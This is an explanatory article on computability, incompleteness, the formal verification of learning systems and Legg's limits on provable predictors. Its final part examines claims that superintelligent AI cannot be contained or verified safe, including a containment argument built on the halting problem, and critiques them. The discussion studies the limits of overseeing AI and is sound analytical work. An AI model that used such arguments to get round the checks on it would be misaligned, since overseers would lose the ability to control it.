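# The limits of formal verification for learning systems, and whether intelligence can be computed

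## How being computable, being correct and being proved correct differ

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer program does what its makers require. Testing checks a program on only some inputs, whereas a proof can cover every input, so engineers use proofs where a failure would kill people or lose a great deal of money. The method developed around programs that people write line by line. In machine learning, a training procedure instead adjusts the numbers inside a model, often a neural network, until its outputs fit a set of examples, and nobody writes down the resulting rule.

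That change has revived some old questions. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can carry out certain mathematical tasks, and that any consistent list of axioms leaves some truths of arithmetic unproved. People have since concluded from these theorems that nobody can ever trust a learning machine, that a truly intelligent machine cannot exist, or that human thought or artistic judgement must be something other than computation. Some of these inferences are much better than others, and many of the bad ones use "computable", "correct" and "provable" as if they meant the same thing.

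### Algorithms and what they can decide

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a person or a machine can carry out step by step, without judgement or luck. Turing made this idea precise in *On Computable Numbers* (1936) with an imaginary machine that has finitely many internal states, an endless tape of cells, and a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time according to a fixed table. Church had just published a definition that looked different, and Turing noted that the two were equivalent. All the other serious proposals turned out to be equivalent too. The claim that these definitions capture everything people mean by "computable in principle" is the Church-Turing thesis, which mathematicians uniformly accept, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004). It is a thesis and not a theorem because "computable in principle"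 is an informal idea.

A function is computable if some algorithm, given any input, stops after finitely many steps with the right output. The definition requires only that such an algorithm exist. For example, suppose a function returns 1 on every input if the answer to some unsettled yes-or-no question in mathematics is yes, and 0 on every input if it is no. That function is computable because one of two one-line programs computes it, although nobody knows which one.

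A set of numbers is decidable if one algorithm correctly answers, for every number, whether it belongs to the set. A set is listable (textbooks say "recursively enumerable") if an algorithm can print its members one by one, perhaps for ever and in no useful order. If one algorithm lists the members and another lists the non-members, the set is decidable, because any number will eventually appear on one of the two lists. From the list of members alone, we can eventually confirm that a number belongs to the set, but we can't rule out a number because it hasn't appeared yet, since it may appear later.

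A program is a string of symbols, so one program can take another as input. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose an algorithm H solved this problem in every case. Then one could write a program q that takes a program p and uses H to determine whether p stops when given its own text. If H returns yes, q loops forever; if H returns no, q stops. When q is given its own text, it therefore stops exactly if it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist and the halting problem is undecidable.

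Stephen Kleene gave this self-referential proof in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in 1958, though textbooks usually credit the argument to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that the word "halt" does not occur in Turing's paper, and that he designed his machines to run for ever, printing the digits of a number. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine whether a given program will ever print a given symbol, a problem that converts easily into the halting problem. Hamkins and Nenu therefore still think it reasonable to give him qualified credit.

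The theorem rules out a single algorithm for all cases, but it does not make any particular case unknowable. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stop if it finds one. For more than three centuries nobody could tell whether such a search would end, until Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem showed that it never does.

An asymmetry between programs that stop and programs that never stop also matters for verification. An algorithm can list the programs that stop by running all programs in rotation, a few steps at a time, and printing each one as it finishes. No algorithm can list exactly the programs that never stop, because we could then decide whether any program halts by waiting to see which list it appears on.

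### What a formal system can prove

A program is correct only relative to a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must do, so proving a program correct requires stating its specification. A specification often consists of a condition on the input and a second condition that the output must satisfy when the input meets the first.

The standard of proof here is a formal system, which consists of a precise language, axioms and rules of inference, chosen so that a machine can check whether a given text is a proof. Its theorems are listable, because a machine can check all texts in order of length and output the statement that each valid proof establishes. Robinson arithmetic is a very weak example, with seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication. Peano arithmetic adds the principle of induction. ZFC set theory is strong enough for all ordinary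 mathematics. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if it proves only true statements.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives, is as follows. Let F be a formal system that contains Robinson arithmetic. Then one can mechanically construct, from the description of F, a sentence G such that:

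- if F is consistent, F does not prove G;
- if F is 1-consistent, F does not prove the negation of G.

A system is 1-consistent if it proves no false statement of the form "there is a number with property A", where a machine can check whether any given number has property A. "This program eventually stops" has that form, because it means that there is a number of steps after which the program has finished. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence, which the system can neither prove nor disprove as long as it is consistent. The theorem also covers systems, such as ZFC, that can reproduce Robinson arithmetic in their own vocabulary.

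Gödel assigned numbers to formulas and proofs, so that statements about provability in F become statements of arithmetic. He then built a sentence G that F proves equivalent to "no number encodes a proof of G in F". If F proved G, the proof would have a code number, and F could verify that this number encodes a proof of G. F would then also prove that a proof of G exists, which amounts to the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G (for the standard choice of coding formula) is true.

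The second incompleteness theorem concerns the sentence Cons(F), which states in the same code that F has no proof of 0 = 1. If F is consistent and contains a little more arithmetic than the first theorem needs, F does not prove Cons(F). This is because the argument of the previous paragraph can be carried out within F, so F proves "if Cons(F), then G", and a proof of Cons(F) would yield a proof of G. The theorem also requires the formula that stands for "provable in F" to satisfy the derivability conditions. With Rosser's artificial version of that formula, F does prove a sentence that looks like a statement of its own consistency.

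Both theorems are about what one system proves. They don't show that some truths are unprovable in an absolute sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a common misreading. Any sentence that F leaves open is provable in some other system, if only one that adds the sentence as an axiom. Stronger systems that mathematicians already accept can also prove some of these sentences. For example, ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The theorems also don't apply to every mathematical theory. The theory of addition alone settles every statement in its language, and Alfred Tarski showed that the elementary theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication does too. Logicians sometimes call a sentence like G "undecidable", which can be confused with the undecidability of the halting problem. A sentence like G is undecidable only relative to a particular system,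 which neither proves nor refutes it. In the sense used for halting, an undecidable question is an infinite family of questions that no single algorithm answers correctly in every case.

### Four claims about one program

One can make at least four separate claims about a program: that it computes something, that it meets its specification, that a particular formal system proves it meets its specification, and that people have good reason to rely on it.

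The specification for a sorting program is that, for any finite list of numbers, the output contains the same numbers in ascending order, each as many times as in the input. A program that drops repeats computes a definite function but fails this specification, because it turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3.

A program can also meet its specification when a given formal system cannot prove that it does. For example, a program might check the proofs of Peano arithmetic one by one and stop only if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If its specification is that it never stops, the program meets it, because Peano arithmetic is consistent. But a proof of this within Peano arithmetic would amount to a proof of Peano arithmetic's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. ZFC can prove that the program never stops. A claim that a program "cannot be proved correct" therefore needs to specify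 the formal system.

Suppose the sorting specification carelessly required only that the output be in ascending order. A program that returns the empty list on every input would satisfy it, and a few lines of Peano arithmetic would prove this, but the program would be useless for sorting.

The formal system can also be at fault. Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent is itself a consistent system, because a contradiction in it would amount to a proof in Peano arithmetic of Peano arithmetic's consistency. Yet it proves that a program searching for a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic eventually stops, which is false. A proof that a program is correct can therefore be trusted only if the system behind it is sound, and consistency does not guarantee soundness.

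Reliance, unlike computability, correctness and proof, comes in degrees and depends on evidence. It can also be justified without a proof. People have excellent reason to trust a sorting routine that has run on millions of machines for decades, even if no one has ever verified it.

### Verifiers, and what there is to verify in machine learning

Proofs about real programs are long and tedious, so engineers leave much of the work to programs called verifiers. A verifier takes a program and a property and tries to prove that the program has the property. It is sound if it never certifies a program that lacks the property, and complete if it certifies every program that has it. Soundness or completeness alone is easy to achieve, because a verifier can be sound by certifying nothing or complete by certifying everything.

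The halting problem limits which properties can have a verifier that is both sound and complete. A verifier can certify that a program halts by running it and issuing a certificate when it stops. This method is sound and complete, but it never gives an answer for a program that runs forever. No sound and complete verifier exists for the property of never halting, even with unlimited time, because its certificates would amount to a list of the programs that never halt, and no algorithm can produce that list. Rice's theorem extends undecidability from halting to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

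Those results are about programs in general. Neural networks are a narrower class, and complete verifiers exist for many of them. As Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues describe in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, a complete verifier writes the network and the negation of the specification as one set of constraints and searches for a solution. A solution is a concrete input on which the network breaks the specification. If there is none, the specification holds. This search becomes very slow on large networks. Incomplete verifiers replace the network's exact behaviour with a looser approximation that includes it. They remain sound and handle larger models, but they raise false alarms about networks that meet the specification.

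In machine learning, it also matters whether a proof of correctness is about the training procedure, the trained model or a single output.

A proof about the training procedure covers data that nobody has collected yet. It might establish that, for any source of examples in a stated class, the procedure will return a model that errs on fewer than 5 per cent of new cases, with 95 per cent probability. A particular model it returns could still err on 5 per cent or more.

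A trained model is a fixed program, and a proof about it covers all inputs in some range. The typical specification is local robustness, which means that no alteration below a set size changes the label the network gives a particular photograph. Dolcetti and colleagues also mention a network trained for aircraft collision avoidance, for which a verification algorithm proved safety specifications. They observe that most research on verifying neural networks concerns models after training. Such proofs no longer apply once the model is retrained or otherwise changed.

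A proof about a single output covers only that output, so each new output needs its own check. If a model answers that the factors of 391 are 17 and 23, anyone can confirm this by multiplying them, without knowing how the model works or how often it is wrong. When an output is harder to check, it can come with a certificate, a record that a small trusted program checks.

### Learning that succeeds without announcing it

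E. Mark Gold gave one of the earliest exact accounts of what a guarantee about a learning procedure could be. His 1967 abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, defines a language as a set of strings over a finite alphabet. The learner is an algorithm that receives one piece of information about an unknown language at each step and guesses which language it is, and the steps continue for ever. It learns a class of languages "in the limit" if, for every language in the class, its guesses are all the same and all correct after some finite time. The definition does not require anyone to recognise when that time has come.

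Which languages are learnable in this sense depends heavily on the information the learner receives. Gold found that a learner that sees only strings belonging to the language cannot learn even the regular languages, a very simple class. If the learner is also told which strings do not belong, it can learn far richer classes. With positive examples alone, the learner can guess a language that is too large. To learn an infinite language, it must settle on that language after seeing finitely many strings. But those strings also form a finite language, and if that is the correct one, no later example will contradict the guess.

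A small case shows the whole idea. Let the data be an endless sequence of 0s and 1s that repeats some block over and over, and let the task be to find the length of the shortest such block, the period. The learner guesses the smallest number p such that every symbol seen so far matches the one p places before it, wherever there is one. Suppose the block is 01011:

| Symbols seen | Guess |
|---|---|
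| 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 2 |
| 010 | 2 |
| 0101 | 2 |
| 01011 | 5 |
| 010110 | 5 |

From here on the guess stays at 5. In general, the true period always fits the data. Every smaller number eventually fails to fit, because otherwise it would be the period, and a number that fails is ruled out permanently. So the guess only increases, changes finitely many times, and settles on the true period.

No one who sees only the data can tell when the guess has stopped changing for good. After a thousand symbols of 01011 repeated, the guess has been 5 for a long time. But another sequence starts with the same thousand symbols, then has a 1 where the pattern calls for a 0, and repeats that whole block of 1,001 symbols. Any rule that declared the guess final after a thousand symbols would be wrong about one of the two sequences, and a rule that waits for a million symbols fails for the same reason. The Stanford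 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) borrows a phrase from William James to say that "no bell tolls" when inquiry has reached the truth. There is a complete proof that the learning procedure works, but at no stage can anyone prove from the data alone that the current hypothesis is right.

The same holds if the learner's job is to predict the next symbol by copying the one p places back. Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it makes no errors after some point, and explicitly does not require anyone to know where that point is. By that standard, a program of a few lines learns every repeating sequence, including one whose repeating block is a million random digits. Each prediction is easy to check once the next symbol appears.

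A designer who has information from outside the data can make the learner signal when its guess is final. If she knows that no sequence has a period above 100, she can have the learner declare its guess final after 200 symbols, because every wrong candidate below the true period will have failed to match the data by then. PAC learning, a later statistical account, also fixes the number of examples in advance, but allows a small error and a small chance of failure.

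## Programs and predictors that work but cannot be proved to work

Sometimes a formal system cannot prove that a correct program meets its specification only because of how the program is written, and rewriting the program makes a proof possible. For some tasks, though, the system cannot prove any program correct, however it is written.

### A program that always returns 0

Let T be a consistent formal system strong enough for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to apply. A program can check whether a given text is a proof of 0 = 1 in T, returning 1 if it is and 0 otherwise. Checking a proof is mechanical and always ends, so the program always gives an answer. Since T is consistent, no such proof exists and the answer is always 0. But "this program returns 0 on every input" is another way of stating Cons(T), the claim that T is consistent, which T does not prove.

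For any particular text, T can prove that the program ends in 0, using a proof that goes through the run step by step, but no proof in T covers all texts at once.

A one-line program that ignores its input and returns 0 computes the same function, and even a very weak system proves that it always returns 0. T fails only to prove that the two programs agree. An engineer who needed this function would lose nothing by writing the short program.

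### Functions with no provable program

A program is total if it stops with an answer on every input. A function is provably total in T if T proves at least one program for it total. The function that always returns 0 is provably total, even if T cannot prove some other programs for it total. Some computable functions have no program that T proves total.

An algorithm can list T's theorems, so it can also list all the programs that T proves total, as p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. Let f(n) be one more than the number pₙ returns on input n. To compute f(n), we list programs until we reach pₙ, run it on n and add 1. If T is sound, every program on the list stops on every input, so f is computable. Suppose T proved some program for f total. That program would be on the list, say as p₁₂. On input 12 it would return f(12), which by definition is one more than what p₁₂ returns on input 12. That is impossible,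 so T proves no program for f total.

Veldhuizen's *Tradeoffs in Metaprogramming* makes the same argument for programming languages. If an algorithm can recognise the valid programs of a language, and all of them are total, then some total computable function has no program in that language. A designer who rules out all endless loops must therefore also give up some functions that could be computed by programs that always halt.

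ZFC is stronger than Peano arithmetic and proves it sound, so ZFC proves that the function f built from Peano arithmetic is total. But there is another total function that ZFC cannot prove total, and the same is true of every sound system stronger than ZFC.

Logicians know exactly how fast a function can grow and still be provably total in Peano arithmetic. *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) describes a sequence of increasingly fast-growing functions, indexed by ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. For each function that Peano arithmetic proves total, some function in this sequence eventually outgrows it. The next function after the whole sequence is computable, but it outgrows every function that Peano arithmetic proves total, so Peano arithmetic cannot prove it total.

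The same argument applies even when the outputs are only 0 or 1. Let f(n) be 1 if pₙ returns 0 on n, and 0 otherwise. Then T proves no program for f total. Every program for f must also exceed any provably total time limit t(n) on some inputs. Suppose one always finished within t(n) steps. We could then add a timer that stops the program after t(n) steps and returns 0 if it has not finished. The timer would never go off, so the program would still compute f, but T would prove it total because of the timer, which contradicts the fact that T proves no program for f total.

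Even fairly weak systems can prove that functions such as 2ⁿ are total. Any function that a computer can compute in a practical amount of time therefore has a program that T proves total, because the program can include a timer with such a function as its limit. The timer guarantees only that the program stops, and T may still be unable to prove that the program's answers are right.

Some ordinary questions about correctness also stay open no matter how the program is written. A context-free grammar is a finite set of rewriting rules, like those that define the syntax of a programming language. Some languages generated by these grammars are regular, meaning that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise them. *Independence Results about Context-Free Languages and Lower Bounds* (1984) shows that for any sound formal system, there is a non-regular context-free language that the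 system cannot prove to be non-regular, whichever grammar is used to generate it.

### The cost of a proof in program length

Even where a provable program exists, it may be much longer than the program it replaces. *Relative Succinctness of Representations of Languages and Separation of Complexity Classes* (Hartmanis and Baker, 1979) compares all yes-or-no programs that run in polynomial time with the verified ones, which a given sound formal system proves to run in polynomial time. A program runs in polynomial time if, for some fixed number k, it takes at most k + nᵏ steps on every input of length n.

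Requiring a proof does not reduce what the programs can compute, because we can add a timer set to k + nᵏ steps to any polynomial-time program. But it can make the programs much longer. For any computable function h, however fast it grows, some polynomial-time program of length s has no verified equivalent shorter than h(s). Adding a timer doesn't avoid this, because k may be so large that writing it down takes that much space.

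The proof uses B(r), the longest running time of any program of length up to r that eventually stops. No computable function can bound B(r). If one did, we could solve the halting problem by running a program for that long and concluding that it will never stop if it hasn't by then. For each r, Hartmanis and Baker construct a short program that works through the verified programs of length up to B(r) and gives the opposite answer to each of them on some input. Because it can't calculate B(r) directly, it runs all programs of length up to r for longer and longer and uses the longest finishing time found so far, which eventually equals B(r). Once it has done this for every verified program up to that length, it always answers no.

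This program therefore answers yes on only finitely many inputs. A table of those inputs would do the same job, and the formal system could easily prove that it works, but the table would have to be longer than B(r). Veldhuizen gives a milder example. A few lines of code can return x + 1 for every x below 10¹⁰⁰ and run forever on anything larger. In a language that allows only tables of inputs and outputs, the same function needs a program too long to fit into the observable universe.

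Hartmanis found a similar gap in 1980 for pushdown automata, machines whose only memory is a stack. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next steps, while a deterministic one has at most one. *Descriptional Complexity of Finite Automata* (Salomaa, Salomaa and Smith, 2023) reports that no computable function bounds how much larger an equivalent deterministic machine may have to be, even if the nondeterministic one comes with a formal proof that such a machine exists. In 1983 Hartmanis turned the method into a general technique, based on Gödel's discovery that extra axioms can shorten some proofs by more than any computable amount.

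A proof can also make a short program possible. Hartmanis and Baker consider the satisfiability problem, which is to determine whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. If a formal system proves that a particular immense program with a polynomial timer solves this problem, then a small program can solve it too. The small program searches the system's proofs until it finds a proof that some timed program solves satisfiability, and then runs that program on the formula. The search takes the same time for every formula, so the small program also runs in polynomial time.

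It isn't clear how much this matters outside the theory. The programs in these proofs are built only to contradict other programs. Hartmanis and Baker did not know of a natural problem that has a reasonably short, nearly optimal program but whose optimal programs are all too large to use. They did suspect that size might partly explain why people fail to find optimal programs.

### Whether every true safety property has a proof

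Some advocates of provably safe AI have been more optimistic about what proofs must exist. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark have proposed mathematical proof as a foundation for AI safety. Omohundro defended the idea in a comment on the LessWrong post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, writing that Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees "a formal proof of any safety property which actually holds". If that were right, any safe system could be proved safe with enough effort.

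In 1929, Gödel proved the completeness theorem for first-order logic, the usual language of formal systems such as Peano arithmetic and ZFC. A model of a set of axioms is any structure in which all the axioms are true. The theorem is that any sentence true in every model of the axioms can be proved from them.

A safety property that "actually holds" for a program is true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which count the program's steps. These numbers are one model of Peano arithmetic, but there are also non-standard models, which contain all the ordinary numbers plus extra elements larger than every one of them. The program that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic never stops, but Peano arithmetic does not prove this. By the completeness theorem, there is therefore a model in which the program stops after a non-standard number of steps. No computer will ever reach such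 a step, but the model is enough to rule out a proof that the program never stops. Omohundro's claim fails because the completeness theorem guarantees a proof only when a statement is true in every model, and a property that actually holds may be true only in some.

Second-order axioms, which also cover all sets of numbers, exclude the non-standard models. But the completeness theorem doesn't hold for second-order logic, and no mechanical proof system can derive everything that follows from such axioms. Adding the unproved safety property as an axiom makes it provable, but nobody learns anything from the proof, because one must already know that the property is true to add it safely.

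The claim is correct for properties with a fixed limit. Suppose we want to prove that a controller with finite memory will not open two valves at once in its next million steps, whatever signals it receives. If the signals come from a finite set, the controller has finitely many possible runs, and a proof can check them one at a time. Even a very weak formal system can do this. As *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) explains, such a system can also prove, for any particular n, that no proof of n symbols or fewer in a consistent system T ends in a contradiction, by checking all the candidates. Real machines have finite memories and wear out, so one could defend a version of Omohundro's claim this way, without using the completeness theorem.

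But a proof that goes through every case may be far too long to use. A program that reads 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10³⁰. At a billion inputs per second, checking them all would take about 40 trillion years. Usually a general argument covers many cases at once, and much of the skill in formal verification is finding it. For some bounded properties, however, logicians have proved that no short proof exists in the formal system being used.

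The best-known example is the bounded statement about contradictions in T. It takes only about log n symbols to write, since we can write n in digits. Harvey Friedman proved that its shortest proof in T has at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0. Pavel Pudlák proved that a proof of polynomial length in n exists. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out that the lower bound is therefore exponential in the length of the statement. This bound also implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If T proved its own consistency, it could prove each bounded case by substituting the value of n, which would take only about log n symbols.

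*Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) gives a sharper lower bound on length for one style of proof, n divided by the square of its logarithm, up to a constant factor. For n = 10¹⁰⁰, the statement fits on a line, but its shortest proof, ignoring the constant, has at least around 10⁹⁵ symbols, many more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

A stronger system can avoid such long proofs. Since ZFC proves Peano arithmetic consistent, it can prove every bounded case with a few extra symbols, but this helps only someone who trusts ZFC. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a sceptic who accepts only weaker principles and cares only about contradictions short enough for someone to find. Pudlák and others conjecture that, in such weak systems, the proofs grow faster than any polynomial in n. If they are right, any proof we could show the sceptic would rule out only contradictions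 much shorter than the proof itself.

Omohundro's practical advice doesn't depend on the completeness theorem. In the same discussion, he accepts that nobody can verify arbitrary software and argues that engineers should design systems to be verifiable. The theorems above give no reason to think this is impossible for ordinary programs.

### What a predictor can learn

A program that learns is harder to design in this way, because it is meant to handle data that its designer has not seen. Legg argues that the most powerful learning programs cannot be proved to work. He considers programs that predict the next symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s, and measures how simple a sequence is by its Kolmogorov complexity.

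The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences of flips. The exact value depends on the programming language, but changing the language alters it by at most a constant, because a program of fixed length can translate one language into the other.

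Ray Solomonoff used program length to define an ideal predictor in the 1960s. Solomonoff induction considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It then predicts the next symbol by a weighted vote. It quickly learns to predict any sequence that an algorithm can generate. But no algorithm can carry it out, because it would have to determine which programs will go on to produce another symbol, which is as hard as the halting problem. Legg asked whether some computable predictor could be nearly as simple and nearly as general.

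Legg defines a predictor as a program that, given any finite string of 0s and 1s, stops and returns a guess at the next symbol. It can use unlimited time, memory and data. As before, it learns a sequence if it makes no errors after some point.

Every predictor fails on some sequence. To build one, let each symbol be the opposite of what the predictor guesses from the symbols before it. The predictor is then wrong every time. For example, the learner in the previous section looks for the smallest period p that fits the data and copies the symbol p places back. Suppose it guesses 0 before it has seen anything:

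| Symbols seen | Period | Predicted next | Actual next |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1000 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

This continues forever. The program can learn a repeating block of a million random digits, but it never learns the sequence of a 1 followed by only 0s.

Randomness doesn't help. If the predictor guesses at random according to probabilities it calculates, the sequence can always continue with the symbol that the predictor is less likely to guess, and its guesses are then no more accurate than coin tosses.

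A program can generate the sequence on which a predictor fails by running the predictor and reversing its answers. This program is only a few lines longer than the predictor, so the complexity of the sequence exceeds that of the predictor by at most a constant c.

Suppose that a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It doesn't learn the sequence built to defeat it, so that sequence must have complexity above n. The predictor must then have complexity above n − c. So a predictor that can learn all sequences up to a high level of complexity must be about that complex itself.

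Legg also proves that such predictors exist and need be only slightly longer than n bits. The predictor has a number H built in, which is how many programs of up to n bits generate infinite sequences. At each step, it runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until H of them have produced one symbol more than the predictor has seen. It then copies the next symbol of the first of these whose output agrees with the data. As the data grow, programs that eventually stall drop out and programs that generate a different sequence are ruled out, so from some point on every prediction is right.

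The number H takes only about n bits to write down, but no algorithm can calculate it from n. If one could, the predictor could calculate H instead of storing it, and would then be shorter than the previous result allows. Legg's argument therefore proves that the predictor exists but doesn't provide a way to write it.

For any formal system F, once n is large enough, F cannot prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, however mathematicians find the predictor. Infinitely many predictors nevertheless have this ability. Suppose a program searches F's proofs for one showing that a specific predictor has the ability, and prints that predictor and stops if it finds one. The program contains a description of F, some fixed code and the number n, which takes only slightly more than log n bits. Anything it prints therefore has a complexity of at most a constant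 plus slightly more than log n. But a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n has complexity above n − c, which exceeds that limit when n is large, so for large n the search never finds a proof.

Legg states this theorem for any consistent system that can express the claim. The argument above also assumes that whatever F proves about a predictor is true, but consistency is enough if F can prove that powerful predictors must be complex. A proof in F that some predictor is powerful would then lead to a contradiction, because F could also prove from the search program's run that the predictor is simple. Gregory Chaitin had earlier used the same kind of search to show that no consistent system can prove that a particular string's complexity exceeds a certain limit.

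For reasonable formal systems and programming languages, Legg puts the threshold at around 1000 bits, or 125 characters of ordinary text, which is about one sentence. He gives no calculation, but the figure is plausible because the threshold depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe F and a program that checks its proofs. Large neural networks contain billions of adjustable numbers, so one might conclude that the most interesting learning machines are far too complex to be proved to work.

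### Sequences that nobody can compute

Legg writes that developing very general prediction algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental. He extends his theorems to programs that learn to act for rewards, since they too must predict what will happen. He presents the results as a limit on the mathematical analysis of intelligent systems in general.

Another result in the same paper makes this much less worrying. Legg describes one short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program produces the nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all but finitely many n. After seeing n symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. It keeps as candidates the programs that have reproduced all the data and produced at least one more symbol, then predicts the next symbol given by the candidate that comes first on a fixed list. For any sequence in this class,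 a program that generates it fast enough eventually becomes a candidate and remains one. Only finitely many programs come before it on the list, and any of them that would keep causing errors eventually contradicts the data or runs too slowly. After that, the predictor makes no more errors.

Everything here is provable. Legg's proof takes a paragraph, and one could formalize it in Peano arithmetic. The class covers any sequence that people could generate in practice. If the 100th symbol took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, a computer performing a billion billion steps per second would need about 40,000 years to produce it, and the time would double with each further symbol. Legg notes that the result still holds if one replaces 2ⁿ with a much faster growing computable function, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

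Predictors beyond the threshold therefore have an advantage over this short, provable one only on sequences that are practically impossible to compute. To prove that such sequences exist, Legg takes any n and combines all the predictors shorter than n bits into one that always follows whichever has made the fewest errors so far. Legg then builds the sequence that the combination always predicts wrongly. At every step, a predictor with the fewest errors makes another error, so each of them makes infinitely many and none learns the sequence. The sequence has a complexity of only slightly more than n. For large n, the short predictor is among those that fail, but it would learn the sequence if any program could generate it within the 2ⁿ limit. Every program that generates the sequence must therefore break that limit again and again.

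Intelligence does not seem to require success on such sequences. Translating a letter, diagnosing an illness or finding a new proof does not depend on predicting the output of a computation that would outlast the Earth. A system could do all of these very well and still fail to learn some sequence of complexity 1000. Legg's theorem would then not apply to it, because it would lack the predictive power that the theorem shows cannot be proved.

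However, the short predictor is not a model of practical intelligence. To make one prediction after 100 symbols, it would have to run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or roughly 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in total. It may also make an enormous number of errors before its predictions become consistently correct.

Legg considers changing the assumptions by limiting computing time. Limiting only the predictors' time does not help, because the theorems also cover fast predictors. Limiting only the time needed to generate the sequences makes the problem trivial, because a short predictor can then solve it. He suggests limiting both and asking how quickly the predictor learns, though he expects this analysis to be much more difficult. His theorems do not settle what mathematicians can prove about a fast program that learns a restricted class of sequences from a limited amount of data.

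## What Rice's theorem rules out and what it leaves possible

Legg's theorems apply only to predictors far more powerful than anyone is likely to need. Several authors have used a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 to reach a much broader conclusion, that nobody can verify that an advanced AI system is safe.

### The theorem and its proof

A semantic property of a program depends only on what output, if any, the program gives for each input. "Returns 0 on every input" is a semantic property, because two programs that always give the same answers either both have it or both lack it. "Has fewer than 1,000 characters" is not semantic, because adding useless instructions makes a program longer without changing its answers. An algorithm can decide this property by counting characters. Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given semantic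 property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

To prove this, take a semantic property that some programs have and others lack. Let L be a program that loops forever on every input, and suppose that L lacks the property. (If L has it, we can use the opposite property, since an algorithm that decides one also decides the other.) Let A be a program that has the property. To find out whether a program p stops on an input i, we write a program q. On any input x, q first runs p on i and ignores the result, then runs A on x. If p stops on i, q gives the same answers as A, so it has the property. If p never stops on i, q never stops on any input, like L, so it lacks the property. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

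Some facts about a program's behaviour are not semantic in this sense. Whether a program stops within 1,000 steps on input 0 depends on its speed as well as its answers, and we can decide it by running the program for 1,000 steps.

Suppose we call a program safe if it never gives an output from a certain list of forbidden ones. L is then safe, because it gives no output at all. If A is unsafe, the program q is safe exactly when p never stops on i. An algorithm that listed all the safe programs would therefore let us list every case in which a program never stops, which is impossible. So no sound verifier can certify every safe program, even with unlimited time. We can, however, list the unsafe programs by the same method we use to list the programs that stop.

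### From undecidable to unverifiable

The argument about AI usually goes as follows. Safety depends on what an AI system does, so it is a semantic property, and some programs have it while others don't. An advanced AI is a program that can carry out any computation. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether such a program is safe. Therefore, nobody can verify that an advanced AI is safe.

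The best-known version is in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). The paper considers an algorithm that determines whether a program will harm humans on a given input. For any program T and input I, the paper constructs a program that runs T on I in isolation and then runs a routine that harms humans. This program harms humans if and only if T halts on I, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist.

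This proves that no algorithm gives the right answer for every program and every input. To apply it to superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than the best human minds), Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program on any input. They also call a machine "containable" only if some control strategy stops it whenever it would do harm and lets it act in all other cases, so a strategy that prevented all harm but sometimes stopped a harmless action would not count. The title of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, omits both conditions.

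*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) argues from Gödel's theorem and the halting problem that misalignment, the failure of an AI system to act in accordance with human intentions or values, is inevitable in sufficiently general systems. But undecidability can't show that any system is misaligned, because a particular program may be aligned even if no algorithm recognises all the aligned programs.

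Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, relies on earlier theorems, including that of Alfonseca and colleagues, and proves no new one. The claim is weaker than the title suggests. Großmann accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable and that worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify, but considers a general guarantee infeasible for complex systems under open-ended conditions. Such a guarantee may well be infeasible, but Rice's theorem does not establish this for any particular system.

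### All programs and one program

Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied to Alfonseca and colleagues within weeks. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones.

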